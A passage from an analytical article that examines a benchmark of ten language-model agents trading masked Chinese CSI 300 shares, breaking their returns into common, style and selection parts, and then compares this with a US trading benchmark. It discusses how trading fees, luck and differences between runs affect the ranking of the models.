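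In the trading test, a daily message also named the CSI 300 and gave its gain since the start of the run. The identification test may have left out this clue. The researchers say the guessing models received exactly what a blinded agent sees, but their description of the procedure lists only the output of three tools: the market context, the screen and the stock snapshot. Between September 9 and November 15, 2024, the CSI 300 rose 24.30%, twice as much as in any other of the ten short windows. A model that knows the history of Chinese shares could probably recognize a surge of that size, especially if the numbering also revealed a long holiday in the middle.

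Such a model would recognize the surge only once it had begun, so it couldn't use the clue to buy beforehand. But it could recall that the market was then flat from late October to mid-December. Wang warns of the same weakness in the blind US tests, where a model may recognize a famous crash from the market movements around it. Repeating the identification test with the complete daily message, at various points during the long run, would show how serious the problem is.

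There is no sign that the agents profited from guessing the data's dates. The three models that guessed best all finished behind the index, while Claude Opus 4.7, which guessed worse than chance, beat it. Ten models are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the winners' returns evidently didn't depend on guessing dates well.

### Which way the errors would run

If the agents recognized any shares despite the hidden names and dates, their memories should have made them look better than they were. An agent that remembered a share's later rise would have bought it, and the gain would have counted as successful selection. Such memories therefore can't explain why the agents selected shares poorly. The exception would be an agent that acted on a false memory, for example because it had mistaken the date. Even GLM-5.1 got most dates wrong by more than a week. But in the blinded reasons that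 the researchers printed, the agents mention neither dates nor past events, so this probably happened rarely.

Leaked dates would mainly affect the overall return. An agent that knows the market is about to rise can hold more shares, but it still doesn't know which ones to choose. Memory could therefore have affected the study's total returns somewhat more than its figures for stock selection.

Masking can also make an agent look worse than it is by removing knowledge that any investor may legitimately use. An agent that sees only labels doesn't know which companies are banks and which make chips. It can't reason that a rise in one chipmaker's shares might spread to its suppliers, and it may buy five shares from the same industry without noticing. Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat this as a basic limit of the method. A masked test can establish skill if the model does well without recognizing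 the hidden names or dates, but a model that does badly may lack either ability or the information it needed.

In this study, the loss of names can't be the whole explanation. Most of the trained factor models beat the index using only price and volume data, so the data contained something worth trading on, even if it was only an investment style. Names also don't always help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite earlier work in which forecasts from anonymized headlines were better than those from the originals, apparently because general knowledge about a company interfered with how the model interpreted the news.

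Four models traded both with and without names and dates. Even when they could see both, each had a median return below zero in the short windows, while the index was about flat. Restoring the names would therefore probably not have made them good traders on price data. Names might matter more for an agent that can also read news and company accounts, because knowing what a company does is most useful when combined with other information about it.

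## What the portfolios earned, and where the returns came from

Over the 27 months of the main test, the best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, turned its million yuan into about 1.85 million, and the worst, Kimi-K2.6, finished with about 758,000. Holding the CSI 300 would have produced about 1.37 million. Five models beat the index by 19 to 48 percentage points, and the other five trailed it by 15 to 61.

In the table, the worst fall is the largest drop in the account's value from a peak to a later low. Turnover is the sum of all changes in portfolio weights over a year, so 100 means buys and sells that total 100 times the portfolio's value. The last four columns split each model's return into parts, in percentage points, by a method explained below.

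| Model | Total return | Worst fall | Turnover | Common | Style | Selection | Sum of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | −24.5% | 31.9 | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | +70.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | −24.6% | 14.4 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | −15.6% | 14.2 | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 | +53.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | −26.7% | 31.8 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
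| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | −29.4% | 43.7 | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 | +48.6 |
| *CSI 300, bought and held* | +36.9% | | 0 | | | | |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | −29.0% | 24.7 | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 | +33.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | −49.7% | 101.2 | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 | +23.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +1.4% | −42.4% | 73.5 | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 | +18.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | −44.9% | 100.3 | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 | +5.1 |
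| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −45.5% | 85.3 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

Similar returns could come with quite different risks. GPT-5.5 and Doubao-Seed-2.0 both gained about 61%, but GPT-5.5's account fell by a quarter at one point, while Doubao's never fell by more than 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's account fell by half from a peak to a low but still ended slightly above where it started.

### Splitting one day's return

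To split a portfolio's return, the researchers first worked out what each style trait had earned on each day. They took the day's returns for all the shares the agents could trade and fitted this equation to them by regression, which looks for the values that leave as little as possible unexplained:

r(i,t) = f(t) + Σₖ x(i,k,t−1) × λ(k,t) + ε(i,t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r(i,t) | The return of share i on day t, from the previous close to that day's close |
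| f(t) | The common return, which every share receives equally that day |
| x(i,k,t−1) | Share i's exposure to trait k, measured with data from before day t |
| λ(k,t) | What trait k earned on day t for each unit of exposure |
| Σₖ | The sum over the nine traits |
| ε(i,t) | The remainder, which belongs to share i alone |

The researchers knew the returns and the exposures. For each day, they used a regression to estimate one common return, nine trait returns and each share's remainder.

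Exposure is measured in standard deviations from the average share. If a share's momentum is two standard deviations above average, and momentum earned 0.2% per unit that day, then momentum accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the share's return. The researchers limited extreme exposures so that a few unusual shares couldn't dominate the fit. They had to measure exposures before the day began, because otherwise a 10% jump today would raise the share's momentum, which would then be used to explain part of the same jump.

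All nine traits come from prices and trading volumes. Momentum is the return over the past twelve months, excluding the most recent month. Two similar traits measure gains made overnight, between one day's close and the next day's open, and gains made during trading hours. Another is how close the price is to its 52-week high. Two more are volatility over the past 60 days and skewness, which shows whether a share's extreme moves tend to be falls or rises. The last three measure how far the price moves for a given amount of trading, whether volume tends to rise on days when the price does, and how much the amount traded varies from day to day.

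The researchers chose these traits using data from before the test period, so the agents' results couldn't influence the choice. They wanted traits that overlapped little, because a regression can't reliably separate the effects of two nearly identical traits on returns. They measured overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of one trait's variation that the other traits predict. If the others predict 80% of it, the factor is 5, and the estimate of that trait's effect on returns has five times the variance it would have without overlap.

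The same values then split the return of any portfolio:

R(t) = f(t) + Σₖ [Σᵢ w(i,t−1) × x(i,k,t−1)] × λ(k,t) + α(t)

α(t) = Σᵢ w(i,t−1) × ε(i,t)

Here R(t) is the portfolio's return on day t, and w(i,t−1) is the fraction of the account in share i before that day's price moves. Σᵢ is a sum over all the shares, so the square bracket gives the whole portfolio's exposure to trait k. The last term, α(t), is the selection alpha, which is the sum of the remainders of the shares the agent owned, weighted by how much it owned of each.

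Suppose an agent has 60% of its account in share A, 30% in share B and 10% in cash. On a given day, the common return is 0.5% and momentum earns 0.2% per unit. This example leaves out the other eight traits.

| | Share A | Share B | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| Momentum exposure | +2 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Return | +1.5% | −0.1% | +0.87% |
| Common part | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.45 |
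| Style part | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.30 |
| Selection part | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.12 |

The agent made 0.87%, but only 0.12 points came from owning these two shares instead of others with the same momentum.

The example differs from the printed formula only in allowing for cash. The printed formula gives every portfolio the full common return of 0.5%, which is correct only for an agent with no cash. The study's calculation evidently did allow for cash, because the common part of its results ranges from 29.5 to 42.5 points even though all ten agents faced the same market. A model's common part therefore depends on how much of its account was in shares, and on whether it held more of them on good days than on bad ones.

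The common part is closer to the return of the average share than to that of the CSI 300, which gives large companies more weight, so the researchers avoided calling it "market". If smaller companies do better than large ones, an agent that spreads its money evenly can beat the index, and at least some of that gain will appear in the common part.

The method follows the Barra models but has fewer components. MSCI's US model also gives every stock an exposure of exactly 1 to a market factor, but it adds factors for industries. The *USE4 Methodology Notes* (2011) list a country factor among the model's main advances because it isolates the effect of an industry. For Chinese shares, MSCI's *Barra China Equity Model (CNE5) Descriptor Details* (2013) defines ten styles built from 21 measures, including beta, a share's sensitivity to the market. A newer MSCI model for China uses local industry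 classifications and has a factor for state ownership.

The study's nine traits don't include beta, industry or state ownership. If an agent buys five chipmakers and the whole industry falls, most of the loss may be counted in its selection alpha, whereas a model with industry factors would attribute the loss to the industry. The study's "selection" is best read as the part of the return that the common return and nine price-and-volume traits don't explain.

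### Why the parts add up to less than Qwen earned

For Qwen3.6-Plus, the three parts add up to 70.3 points (41.8 + 29.2 − 0.7), but its account grew by 85.3%. The totals differ because the researchers split each day's return into parts and then added up the daily parts, while the account's returns compounded.

An account that gains 10% on two days in a row is up 21%, because the second gain applies to a larger amount. Fluctuations have the opposite effect, since a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% adds up to zero but leaves the account down 1%. A good approximation for the combined result is:

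total return ≈ e^(S − V/2) − 1

S is the sum of the daily returns, and V is the sum of their squares, which is larger for a more volatile account.

Qwen's daily returns added up to 70.3% over 548 days. If it had gained the same percentage every day, that would have compounded to about 102%, but its returns fluctuated. Its Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) was 1.13, which implies volatility of about 29% a year. That makes V, the variance over the whole period, about 0.18, and the formula gives a total return of 85%, almost exactly the reported figure.

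The more volatile accounts gained less than their daily returns added up to, because the fluctuations outweighed the benefit of compounding. Gemini 3.1 Pro's daily returns add up to +23.4%, but its account grew by only 8.3%. GLM-5.1's add up to +5.1%, but its account lost money.

Summing the daily figures keeps the parts separate. When an account compounds, Monday's gain from style also earns Tuesday's common return, and there is no single correct way to divide that extra gain between the two. But the sums are easy to misread. Kimi-K2.6's selection alpha of −77.8 points is the total of its daily remainders, which averaged about −0.14% over 548 days. It doesn't mean that bad choices destroyed 77.8% of the account.

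GPT-5.5's reported total return is 61.3%, but its parts add up to only 36.9 points. Daily returns with that sum can compound to at most about 45%, so no single run could have produced both numbers, and GPT-5.5's three runs probably ended far apart. For example, two runs near +60% and a third near zero would fit if the total return is that of the median run and the parts are averages over all three. That spread would be wide compared with Wang's US tests, where two runs of the same model that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. GPT-5.5's second place is therefore less reliable than the other positions near the top.

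### Selection cost nine of the ten models money

Each of the ten models earned between 47 and 71 points from its exposures (the common and style parts together). The index's daily returns would add up to about 35 points, assuming a volatility of around 20% a year, so all ten models would have beaten the index without the selection part. GLM-5.1's exposures earned 67.0 points, second only to Qwen's 71.0, but it lost 61.9 points through selection and finished with less money than it started with.

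Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive selection alpha, at +0.2 points. That is about 2,000 yuan on the starting account over more than two years, which could easily be luck. The other nine models had negative alphas, ranging from −0.7 for Qwen to −77.8 for Kimi. Klement describes the results of Gemini, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi as "catastrophically negative".

The regression makes the remainders average zero across all the shares each day, when each share is weighted as it was in the fit. An agent that picked shares at random should therefore have ended up near zero before trading costs. Several models did far worse, which a lack of skill alone does not easily explain.

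A selection alpha near zero can also mean that a model hardly selected at all. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squared weights of the holdings. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the equivalent number of equal holdings, so a sum of 0.1 corresponds to ten. By this measure, Kimi held the equivalent of 11 shares and Gemini 15, while Claude Opus 4.7 held about 80, Qwen 200 and Doubao 250. Cash makes a portfolio look more spread out than it is, so the true numbers may be lower. Still, an agent that owns most of the companies in the index has little room to choose well or badly. The small negative alphas of Qwen and Doubao are therefore weaker evidence about their judgment than the large negative alphas of Kimi and Gemini are about theirs.

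Some of the style exposures that Klement calls "accidental" were deliberate. Step-3.5-Flash openly bought shares because they ranked high on recent returns. "Accidental" does fit an agent that buys several similar shares without realizing it. The style part of the returns also doesn't show whether an agent held the same tilt throughout or changed it at the right moments. The attribution shows only that these gains didn't depend on picking particular companies, which doesn't mean the agents earned them by accident.

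The agents' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether their orders would work out. The average gap between that confidence and the proportion of orders followed by a positive return ranged from 25 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 43 for Doubao. A model that typically stated a confidence of about 80% or 90% and was right about half the time would have a gap of this size. The measure doesn't show the direction of the error, but overconfidence is by far the most likely explanation, because the confidence figures in the published example were 0.82 and 0.85.

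### How the ranking changes

The researchers conclude that the models' returns came largely from market and style exposure, but that almost all the variation between models came from selection. Both can be true because exposure contributed a large and similar amount to every model's return, which explains why most of them made money but little of the difference between them. From the lowest model to the highest, the common part of the return varies by 13 points, the style part by 17, and the selection part by 78. If we divide the variance of the summed returns among the three parts, selection accounts for about 97% of it.

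That share depends heavily on the four models at the bottom, which came last because of poor stock selection. Among the five that beat the index, returns from selection differ by only 15 points, slightly less than returns from style. Qwen came first mainly because it leaned further toward styles that did well. Its summed return was 18.5 points higher than Claude's. Style contributed 12.6 points of that lead and the common part 6.8, while selection reduced it by 0.9.

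Ranking the models by selection alpha seems to change the order less than the researchers suggest when they say it "diverges sharply" from ranking by total return. In the table, five of the ten models keep the same place, including the whole bottom four, and three others move by one. Claude Opus 4.7 climbs from fourth to first. GPT-5.5 drops from second to sixth, behind Step-3.5-Flash, which had trailed the index. However, the components of GPT-5.5's return in the attribution don't add up to its total return. Ranked by their sum, it is already fifth, so most of its drop reflects that mismatch.

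The researchers' broader warning is better supported. Qwen leads Claude by 26 points on a leaderboard based on total return, although the two were less than one point apart in selection. On this evidence, there is no good reason to prefer Qwen for its ability to pick shares.

### The four weakest models traded the most

Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 had the four lowest total returns, the four lowest selection alphas and the four highest turnovers. Even DeepSeek, the least active of these four, traded about 1.7 times as much as MiniMax-M2.7, the most active of the other six.

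| Average of | Turnover | Common | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four weakest models | 90 | +37.1 | +24.1 | −55.3 |
| The other six | 27 | +36.4 | +19.5 | −6.9 |

Turnover counts both purchases and sales, so replacing a whole portfolio once adds 2 to the figure. Gemini and GLM had turnover of about 100, enough to replace everything they owned roughly once a week. Doubao and GPT-5.5 had turnover of about 14, enough to do so about once every seven weeks.

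The four weakest models got slightly more from the common return than the others, and almost five points more from style. The researchers therefore conclude that these models held the right kinds of shares but picked the wrong ones within each kind. The selection figures fit that conclusion, but heavy trading could produce similar figures, because trading costs reduce returns even when the choices are no worse than average.

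Within each group, the link between how much a model traded and its selection alpha disappears. GPT-5.5 traded less than any other model except Doubao but had the worst selection alpha of its group. Of the four weakest models, Gemini traded the most but lost the least through selection. Kimi lost the most, though it traded less than Gemini and GLM.

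## How far the figures support the claim that AI cannot pick stocks

Klement bases the argument on the contrast between the models' returns and the attribution of those returns. Half the models beat the index even with company names hidden, but only one had a selection alpha above zero. Klement concludes that, at least in stock picking, AI is still "some ways away" from making people more productive.

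That is milder than the headline, because "cannot" suggests a lasting inability, whereas a tool that doesn't help a fund manager today may help next year. The post also continues an argument from Klement's March Reuters column, *Investors can still outwit AI, but only if they're unpredictable* (Klement, 2026), which described generative AI as just as biased as most humans when a problem requires a judgment call. The Chinese test is weak evidence for that view, because its agents worked almost entirely from tables of numbers.

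### The post, the headline and the paper

The returns and alphas in Klement's post match those in the paper, but the post's description of the study is less exact, including on the test's length and the "public information" the agents had. The researchers hid the identities of the 300 companies in one index, not of every company in the Chinese market. Klement also describes the attribution as the usual Barra method, but the study's version has no industry factors, so returns from a bet on an industry can be counted in the figure that Klement calls stock-picking alpha.

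The word "AI" in the headline covers the trained factor models in the same test as well as the language models, and most of the trained models beat the index. The best, SFM, gained 86.6%, slightly more than Qwen3.6-Plus. Klement doesn't mention them. Their gains don't refute the headline, though, because Zhu and colleagues split returns into common, style and selection parts only for the language models. Without the same split for the trained models, we can't tell whether any program in the test picked shares well, or how much selection alpha a trader could have found in price data alone.

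The paper's conclusion is more cautious than the headline. It reports "limited evidence of persistent stock-selection alpha" and does not claim that language models cannot produce it. The introduction goes further and calls the nine negative alphas "measurably negative", but the paper gives no error margins to show which of them are.

Klement was still right to rely on the attribution. Ranking the models by returns would have made half of them appear able to beat the market, even with identical conditions for every model and hidden company names. It is less clear how much the negative alphas reveal about the models' judgment.

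### How much could be luck

Zhu and colleagues planned to show the spread of results across repeat runs, but their table for the main test has only one figure per model. Their planned significance tests compare the same model under different conditions, so they don't show whether an alpha differs from zero.

Wang's US benchmark can serve as a rough substitute. Its alpha for a single run of about a year had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. The chance error in a sum grows with the square root of time. The Chinese test covered 548 trading days, or about 2.17 years, so the equivalent error is 7.2 × √2.17, or about 10.6 points.

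An alpha within about 21 points of zero could be luck, by the usual rule of two standard errors. Six of the ten models are in that range, from Claude Opus 4.7 at +0.2 to GPT-5.5 at −14.9. The other four are well outside it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's alpha of −38.5 is 3.6 standard errors below zero, and Kimi-K2.6's −77.8 is more than seven below.

The same margin also makes real skill hard to detect. To stand out from luck, a model needed selection gains of about 21 points over the test, or nearly 10 points a year. A model that could really add 3 points a year by choosing shares would be valuable to any fund, but its expected selection alpha over the test would be 6.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The lack of a clearly positive alpha is therefore weak evidence that none of the ten models has any skill.

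Wang's agents held at most ten stocks and kept much of their money in cash, so their error margin may not suit every portfolio in the Chinese test. A second estimate uses each model's own concentration. If the stock-specific remainders of different shares are independent and equally volatile, luck moves selection alpha by about this much:

chance error = σ × √H × √T

Here σ is the yearly volatility of one share's remainder, H is the sum of the squared portfolio weights, and T is the length of the test in years. The study doesn't report σ, but 35% is a reasonable round figure for fairly volatile shares. Kimi's portfolio had an H of 0.090, so its chance error is 35 × 0.30 × 1.47, or about 15 points. Doubao-Seed-2.0's portfolio held far more companies and had an H of 0.004, so its error is 3 points.

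These errors are probably too small for portfolios with several shares from one industry, because such shares move together. But the published alphas are averages over three runs, which cancels some of the luck if the runs held different shares. The two methods agree on nine of the ten models. The exception is Step-3.5-Flash, whose alpha of −13.7 could be luck by Wang's margin but is 2.4 standard errors below zero by the second method.

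### Trading costs inside the selection figures

GLM-5.1 traded 100 times the value of its account each year. At the study's average fee of 0.1% of the amount traded, this cost it about 10% of its account a year, or about 22 percentage points over the whole test.

The formula for selection alpha leaves out fees, since it only adds up the remainders of the shares an agent owned, but the published figures seem to include them. GLM's three parts add up to +5.1 points. If that were its return before fees, its return after fees would be about −16.7 points, and the account would have lost at least 15%, but it lost 3.6%.

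The same is true of two other models that traded heavily. If Kimi's sum of −23.7 points excluded fees, its account would have lost at least 34%, but it lost 24.2%. On the same assumption, Gemini's account would have gained at most 1.4%, but it gained 8.3%. The sums must therefore be returns after fees. The common and style parts come from multiplying a portfolio's exposures by market-wide returns, which don't include fees, so the fees are almost certainly in the selection part.

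The next table adds them back. The study reports only the first column of figures. The fees are estimated from each model's turnover, and the last column is calculated with the concentration formula above. All figures are in percentage points and cover the whole test.

| Model | Selection, as reported | Estimated fees | Selection before fees | Chance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.2 | 6.9 | +7.1 | 6 |
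| Qwen3.6-Plus | −0.7 | 6.9 | +6.2 | 4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −4.7 | 3.1 | −1.6 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | −7.4 | 9.5 | +2.1 | 9 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | −13.7 | 5.4 | −8.3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −14.9 | 3.1 | −11.8 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −38.5 | 22.0 | −16.5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | −43.0 | 16.0 | −27.0 | 8 |
| GLM-5.1 | −61.9 | 21.8 | −40.1 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −77.8 | 18.5 | −59.3 | 15 |

Before fees, three models have positive selection alphas, though all three are small enough to be luck. Gemini's loss also becomes small enough to be luck. Only DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi still have losses too large to attribute to chance. Fees account for about 113 of the 262 points the ten models together lost through selection, or 43%.

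The number of negative alphas also becomes less striking. If every model had an even chance of a positive or negative alpha, nine or more of the ten would be negative about 1% of the time, and seven or more would be negative 17% of the time. Both figures assume that the models chose independently, but they used the same data and often favored similar shares.

The fee estimates are rough. If the study's turnover includes changes in weight that come from price movements, a portfolio would record a turnover of perhaps 4 a year even without trading, and the true fees would be about 1 point lower. The minimum fee of 5 yuan would make them higher, because it raises the cost of any purchase under 10,000 yuan. Qwen's typical holding was worth roughly 5,000 yuan at the start. If Qwen traded in amounts of that size, its fees came to nearly 9 points instead of 7, and its selection alpha before fees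 was about +8.

Fees matter about as much in other tests of trading agents. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several language models share the work of a trading firm. Over one year and five stocks, its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. None of the 18 studies in their review fully met their standard for reporting costs, which requires a commission and at least one other expense or obstacle, such as the gap between buying and selling prices. The Chinese test includes a commission and blocks some trades at the daily price limits, but it doesn't account for that gap, so real trading would probably have cost more.

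The result after fees is the right one for investors considering such an agent, because they would pay those fees. But a model that picks average shares and replaces them every week has a different fault from one that picks bad shares, and could improve by trading less. Klement's headline is about picking shares, but for most of the ten models the published alphas don't separate the two faults.

### What the largest losses may consist of

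DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi lost between 27 and 59 points through selection even before fees. Random picking wouldn't explain losses that large, so these models must have made some mistake repeatedly, though not necessarily that of misjudging particular companies.

A likely candidate is a habit of buying shares that had just risen. Step-3.5-Flash openly did this, and the ten models leaned most heavily toward shares that tended to rise during trading hours, on average about one standard deviation more than normal. The study's momentum trait leaves out the most recent month, so if shares that have just jumped tend to fall back, some of the resulting loss will count as selection even though it comes from a mechanical rule. The traits for overnight and daytime gains probably capture part of this effect, but perhaps not all.

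Even a small effect could explain Kimi's whole loss before fees, which averaged about half a percentage point a week. The shares it bought would only need to have typically trailed similar shares by that much in the following week. In that case, the opposite habit would have made money before fees. The researchers could check this by adding the past month's return to their list of traits and rerunning the attribution.

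Trade timing may also have added to the losses. The attribution measures each day from one close to the next, using the weights an agent held beforehand, but the agents traded at the open. On the day of a trade, the calculation treats a sold share as held until the close and ignores a newly bought share's move during the day. If the published totals are the accounts' actual returns, as the fee calculation suggests, the difference is counted in selection alpha. This may have raised the figure for some models and lowered it for others. For GLM and Gemini, the mismatch affected about a fifth of the portfolio on an average day.

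A model can trade heavily and still do well. The trained model XGBoost had a turnover of 102, slightly more than any language model, and gained 66.4%. It traded about as much as GLM and paid about the same fees, so its signals must have been worth more than GLM's.

### GPT-5.5's figures do not fit together

GPT-5.5's total return of 61.3% and its summed return of 36.9 points can't come from the same run. If the first is a median and the second an average, one very poor run could explain the mismatch. Such differences between runs are common. *AlphaForgeBench*, another benchmark for trading models, reports extreme variation between runs of the same model, even with settings meant to remove randomness from its answers.

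The total return and the Sharpe ratio together allow an estimate of what the parts should have added up to in a typical run:

ln(1 + total return) = S − S² / (2 × T × Sharpe²)

S is the sum of the daily returns and T is again 2.17 years. The formula gives sums within about one point of the published ones for Qwen, Claude and Doubao, and within about four for MiniMax. For GPT-5.5, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.98, it gives 55 points, 18 more than the published sum. For Step-3.5-Flash, it gives about 7 points less than the published sum, which suggests that its runs also ended with noticeably different returns.

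The common and style parts of GPT-5.5's return come to 51.8 points. If the typical run had about the same exposures, its selection alpha was around +3, not the published −14.9, which would put GPT-5.5 first among the ten models instead of sixth. The figures may also contain a mistake, since the common and style parts plus the published alpha sum to 36.9, the same as the index's total return for the period. In either case, the published alpha is not a sound basis for conclusions about GPT-5.5's stock picking.

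Xu and colleagues recommend at least three complete runs for each model and a measure of how much the final results varied between runs. The Chinese study included three runs of each model, and publishing all thirty results separately would have shown that variation.

### Owning most of the index

The estimates of about 250 equal holdings for Doubao and 200 for Qwen assume that neither held cash. An agent with 20% of its account split equally among ten shares and the rest in cash would have the same concentration figure as Doubao, 0.004. But Doubao and Qwen earned the most of the ten models from the common return, at 42.5 and 41.8 points, which would be very unlikely if they had kept much of their money in cash. If Doubao held 10% in cash, its figure would correspond to about 200 equal holdings.

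If an agent owns equal amounts of 250 companies and leaves out another 50, those 50 would have to do 30 points worse than the rest for the choice to add 5 points. The agent's selection alpha would therefore probably be small, whether it judged companies well or badly.

Qwen's −0.7 and Doubao's −4.7 are therefore what we should expect from broad portfolios with some fees. Kimi and Gemini held much more concentrated portfolios but also traded heavily. Claude Opus 4.7, with the equivalent of about 80 holdings and moderate turnover, is perhaps the fairest test of the ten. Its selection alpha before fees was about 7 points, slightly more than one standard error above zero.

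### One history, one prompt and ten older models

All thirty trading records come from the same 27 months, and a large part of every return depended on the market's surge in the fall of 2024. If the habit of buying recent winners happened to work badly in this period, it would have hurt many of the records at once, but it might have looked like skill in another period.

The models' behavior also depended on the length of the test. With names and dates hidden, Claude Opus 4.7 had an annual turnover of about 74 in the two-month windows but 32 in the longer test. GPT-5.5 and Doubao also traded about twice as much in the short windows. Buying a first portfolio raises annual turnover more in a short test, but only by about 6 in a two-month window, which is far too little to explain Claude's difference. The selection alphas include trading costs, so they would probably change with the length of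 the test too.

All the agents received the same instructions, which required a decision every trading day and never mentioned alpha. An agent asked to decide only once a month would presumably trade less. The researchers didn't test other instructions, so this particular setup, rather than the models, may have caused some of the losses.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, including the restriction to one Chinese index, and plan to add other markets. They also accept that news, filings and economic data could change how the agents behave. But more information may not be enough, since agents that received headlines in Wang's US tests had no significant alpha either.

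The study also tested only one way of using a language model, in which the model places every order itself. *AlphaForgeBench* instead has models write formulas for ranking shares and combine them into strategies that a program can carry out the same way each time. This avoids erratic daily decisions, and a model that trades badly could still be useful for designing strategies.

Newer models may do better, but the study gives no simple way to predict by how much. Selection alpha didn't obviously follow general ability, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came seventh, behind models from smaller companies such as MiniMax-M2.7 and Step-3.5-Flash. Wang's agents included some newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, but those are not their makers' most powerful ones.

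Other researchers should be able to test the current models, because Zhu and colleagues say they are releasing the trading environment, the scripts and the full evaluation data. If the data include each run's daily returns, anyone could also calculate proper error margins for the original ten models and separate the effect of trading fees from the effect of which shares they chose.

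## Other backtests: US stocks, news and longer periods

The agents in the Chinese study traded without news, in one country and over one period. Other researchers have varied all three. The most detailed of their tests, rta-bench-1 (Wang, November 2026), replays three periods of the US stock market with news headlines.

### Six models in three US markets

Each agent started with $100,000 and could buy shares in 56 large US companies from 11 sectors. After every fifth market close, it received a single prompt describing the market, its holdings, and each stock's recent returns, technical indicators and up to three headlines from the past 72 hours. It replied with its orders and had no tools for further research. It could hold at most ten stocks and couldn't sell short. Orders went through at the next day's opening price, at a cost of at least 0.05% each. Unlike in the Chinese simulation, cash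 earned interest.

The table shows average returns for the runs with names and dates hidden. SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and trend following is a mechanical rule based on moving averages of past prices.

| | 2026, to November 11 | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
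| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| *SPY* | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| *All 56 stocks in equal amounts* | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| *Trend following* | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

All six models did better than SPY in 2022, mainly because they kept more than half of their money in cash. Holding so much cash held back their returns in 2026. In 2020 they moved in and out of the market at the wrong times. Stocks made up 69% of the average account when the market peaked in February but 14% when it bottomed in March. By the end of June, when prices had recovered most of their losses, the share was only 42%.

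The 56 stocks beat SPY by 23 points in 2020 because they are today's largest companies, which have usually done well in the past. Even a trader choosing at random from this list would have looked good that year.

Wang estimated each portfolio's alpha by subtracting from its return what its exposure to the market, company size, growth stocks and momentum would have earned. There were 91 runs, 48 with names and dates hidden and 43 with them visible. Chance could explain the alpha in every run. The average over all the runs, which is more informative than any single result, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1% that includes almost no positive values. Like the selection figures in the Chinese study, these alphas are after trading costs.

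Like the Chinese attribution, this calculation can count a bet on an industry as stock picking, so Wang added a test that doesn't depend on factors. A program replaced the stock in every trade with a random one from the same sector, kept the day and direction, and repeated this 1,000 times. Agents without skill should rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and these agents ranked at the 54th. If the 91 runs were independent, luck would typically move that average by about 3 points, so the result could easily be chance. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th; chance would put four or five in each group. The random substitutes came from the same list of successful companies as the agents' picks, so the list gave the agents no advantage in this comparison.

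The stocks the agents bought also did little better than the ones they sold. Twenty trading days after the trades, the bought stocks were 1.01% ahead of SPY and the sold stocks were 0.94% ahead.

Short selling, which the Chinese rules forbade, didn't solve the problem. In a smaller experiment with three models and nine stocks and index funds, short selling raised returns by 9.0 points in 2022 but lowered them by 14.4 points in 2020, when the agents bet against stocks that had already crashed. Alpha stayed negative in all but one of the settings.

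The six models are small or mid-size, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would trade. Within the group, larger models had no obvious advantage. In the runs with hidden names, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average alpha over the three periods, at +1.6% a year. Llama 3.2 3B, which has just 3 billion parameters, came second at +0.6%. Sonnet had only one such run per period, so its lead could easily be luck.

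### Whether the headlines helped

The prompt gave each stock a news score, which a program calculated from the wording of its recent headlines. Llama traded too rarely to show a pattern, but the other five models tended to buy the stocks with the highest scores. Those scores had a rank correlation of 0.004 with how the stocks did against SPY over the next five days, so they predicted practically nothing.

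To test how much the headlines helped, Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade each of the three periods again, three times with no news and three times with real headlines about the wrong companies. Each condition had 18 runs.

| | Change in total return, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 | −3.4 to +2.7 |
| Another company's headlines | −2.2 | −5.3 to +1.1 |

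Neither change made a measurable difference, although the agents had cited news as the reason for 29% of their original decisions. The intervals are fairly wide, so correct headlines may have added up to about 3 points per period compared with no headlines, or subtracted nearly as much.

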